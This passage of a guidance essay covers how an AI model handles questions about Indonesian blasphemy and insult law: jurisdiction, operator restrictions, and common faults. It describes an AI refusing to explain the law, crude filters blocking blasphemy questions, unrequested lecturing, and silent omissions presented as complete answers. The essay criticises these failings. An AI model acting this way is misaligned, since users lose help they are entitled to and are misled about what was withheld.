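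It is unclear whether Article 4 covers her joke. A prosecutor could argue that offended viewers in Medan experienced the consequences. Her lawyer could reply that the religion articles punish an act of expression and don't require a consequence. If she posts in Indonesian for followers at home and plans to go back, the assistant should mention the legal risk. An Australian who asks for the same joke for a Melbourne comedy night doesn't need the warning.

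Insults to the president are different because Article 5 applies the Code to crimes against the president's dignity even when a foreigner commits them abroad. In practice, Indonesia would have trouble prosecuting someone who never goes there, but someone planning a trip to Bali may want to know about the rule.

A foreigner who is already in Bali is subject to the same offences as an Indonesian.

### If the user is in an operator's product

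An operator can narrow what the assistant does. For example, a bank's customer service bot can decline the joke, the case for atheism and the account of Ahmadi beliefs because none of them concerns banking. It should say plainly, "I can only help with banking questions here," so that the user can go elsewhere and isn't led to think her question was illegal.

Stricter instructions sometimes make sense. A news organisation could tell its drafting tool not to write an accusation against a named person unless the reporter has attached a document. That would slow down the complaint about the official, but also stop the assistant from turning a rumour into a news story.

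An operator shouldn't be able to make the assistant mislead people about the law. If a religious publisher tells its homework helper not to discuss atheism, the helper can decline a pupil's question about it, but it shouldn't tell her that Indonesian law forbids her to ask.

### Faults to avoid

Silent omissions are hard for users to notice. Suppose a user asks for the five main scholarly criticisms of a scripture and the assistant gives her three mild ones under the heading "The main criticisms". She has no reason to look for the others. OpenAI promises to notify users of omissions that the law requires, but an assistant should also tell them when it leaves something out because of its own caution. One sentence is enough, such as "I've left out two criticisms that many readers find offensive", and the user can then ask for them.

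False claims about the law can frighten people out of exercising their rights. For example, an assistant might misread Article 302 and tell a Muslim user that changing religion is a crime in Indonesia, an error that Kompas' *The Criminal Code and Freedom of Religion* (2023) corrects. False reassurance can be worse for the user. If an assistant says "Article 156a is gone, so you can joke about anything", which is half true, the user could be arrested for relying on it.

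An assistant should also be careful with the phrase "Indonesian law". The national Criminal Code recognises customary law in some communities, and a regional regulation can make breaking that customary law punishable. When an assistant answers a question about Article 300, it should therefore mention that the answer covers only the Code and that local rules may differ.

Lecturing is a smaller fault, but it is irritating. Someone in Medan who asks for a joke about a prophet already knows that religion is a sensitive subject. A lecture on interfaith harmony doesn't help her judge whether the police might contact her about the joke. It also implies that her request is shameful, which could hurt her if investigators later read the chat.

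Refusing to explain the law is the least defensible fault, because no position supports it. Nella Sumika Putri, a criminal law lecturer, argues for explaining it in *2026 dan Ancaman Kekacauan Penegakan Pidana* (2026), written as the new Criminal Code, the adjustment law and a new criminal procedure code took effect at almost the same time. She says that public understanding of the law helps to prevent abuses of power, and that ignorance leaves room for manipulation.

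A crude filter could easily block a question about blasphemy law because it contains the word "blasphemy". The person it blocks may be the one who most needs an answer. Someone the police have summoned over a post will probably paste it into the chat and ask which article of the law it might break. An assistant that refuses to read the post can't help them prepare for the interview.
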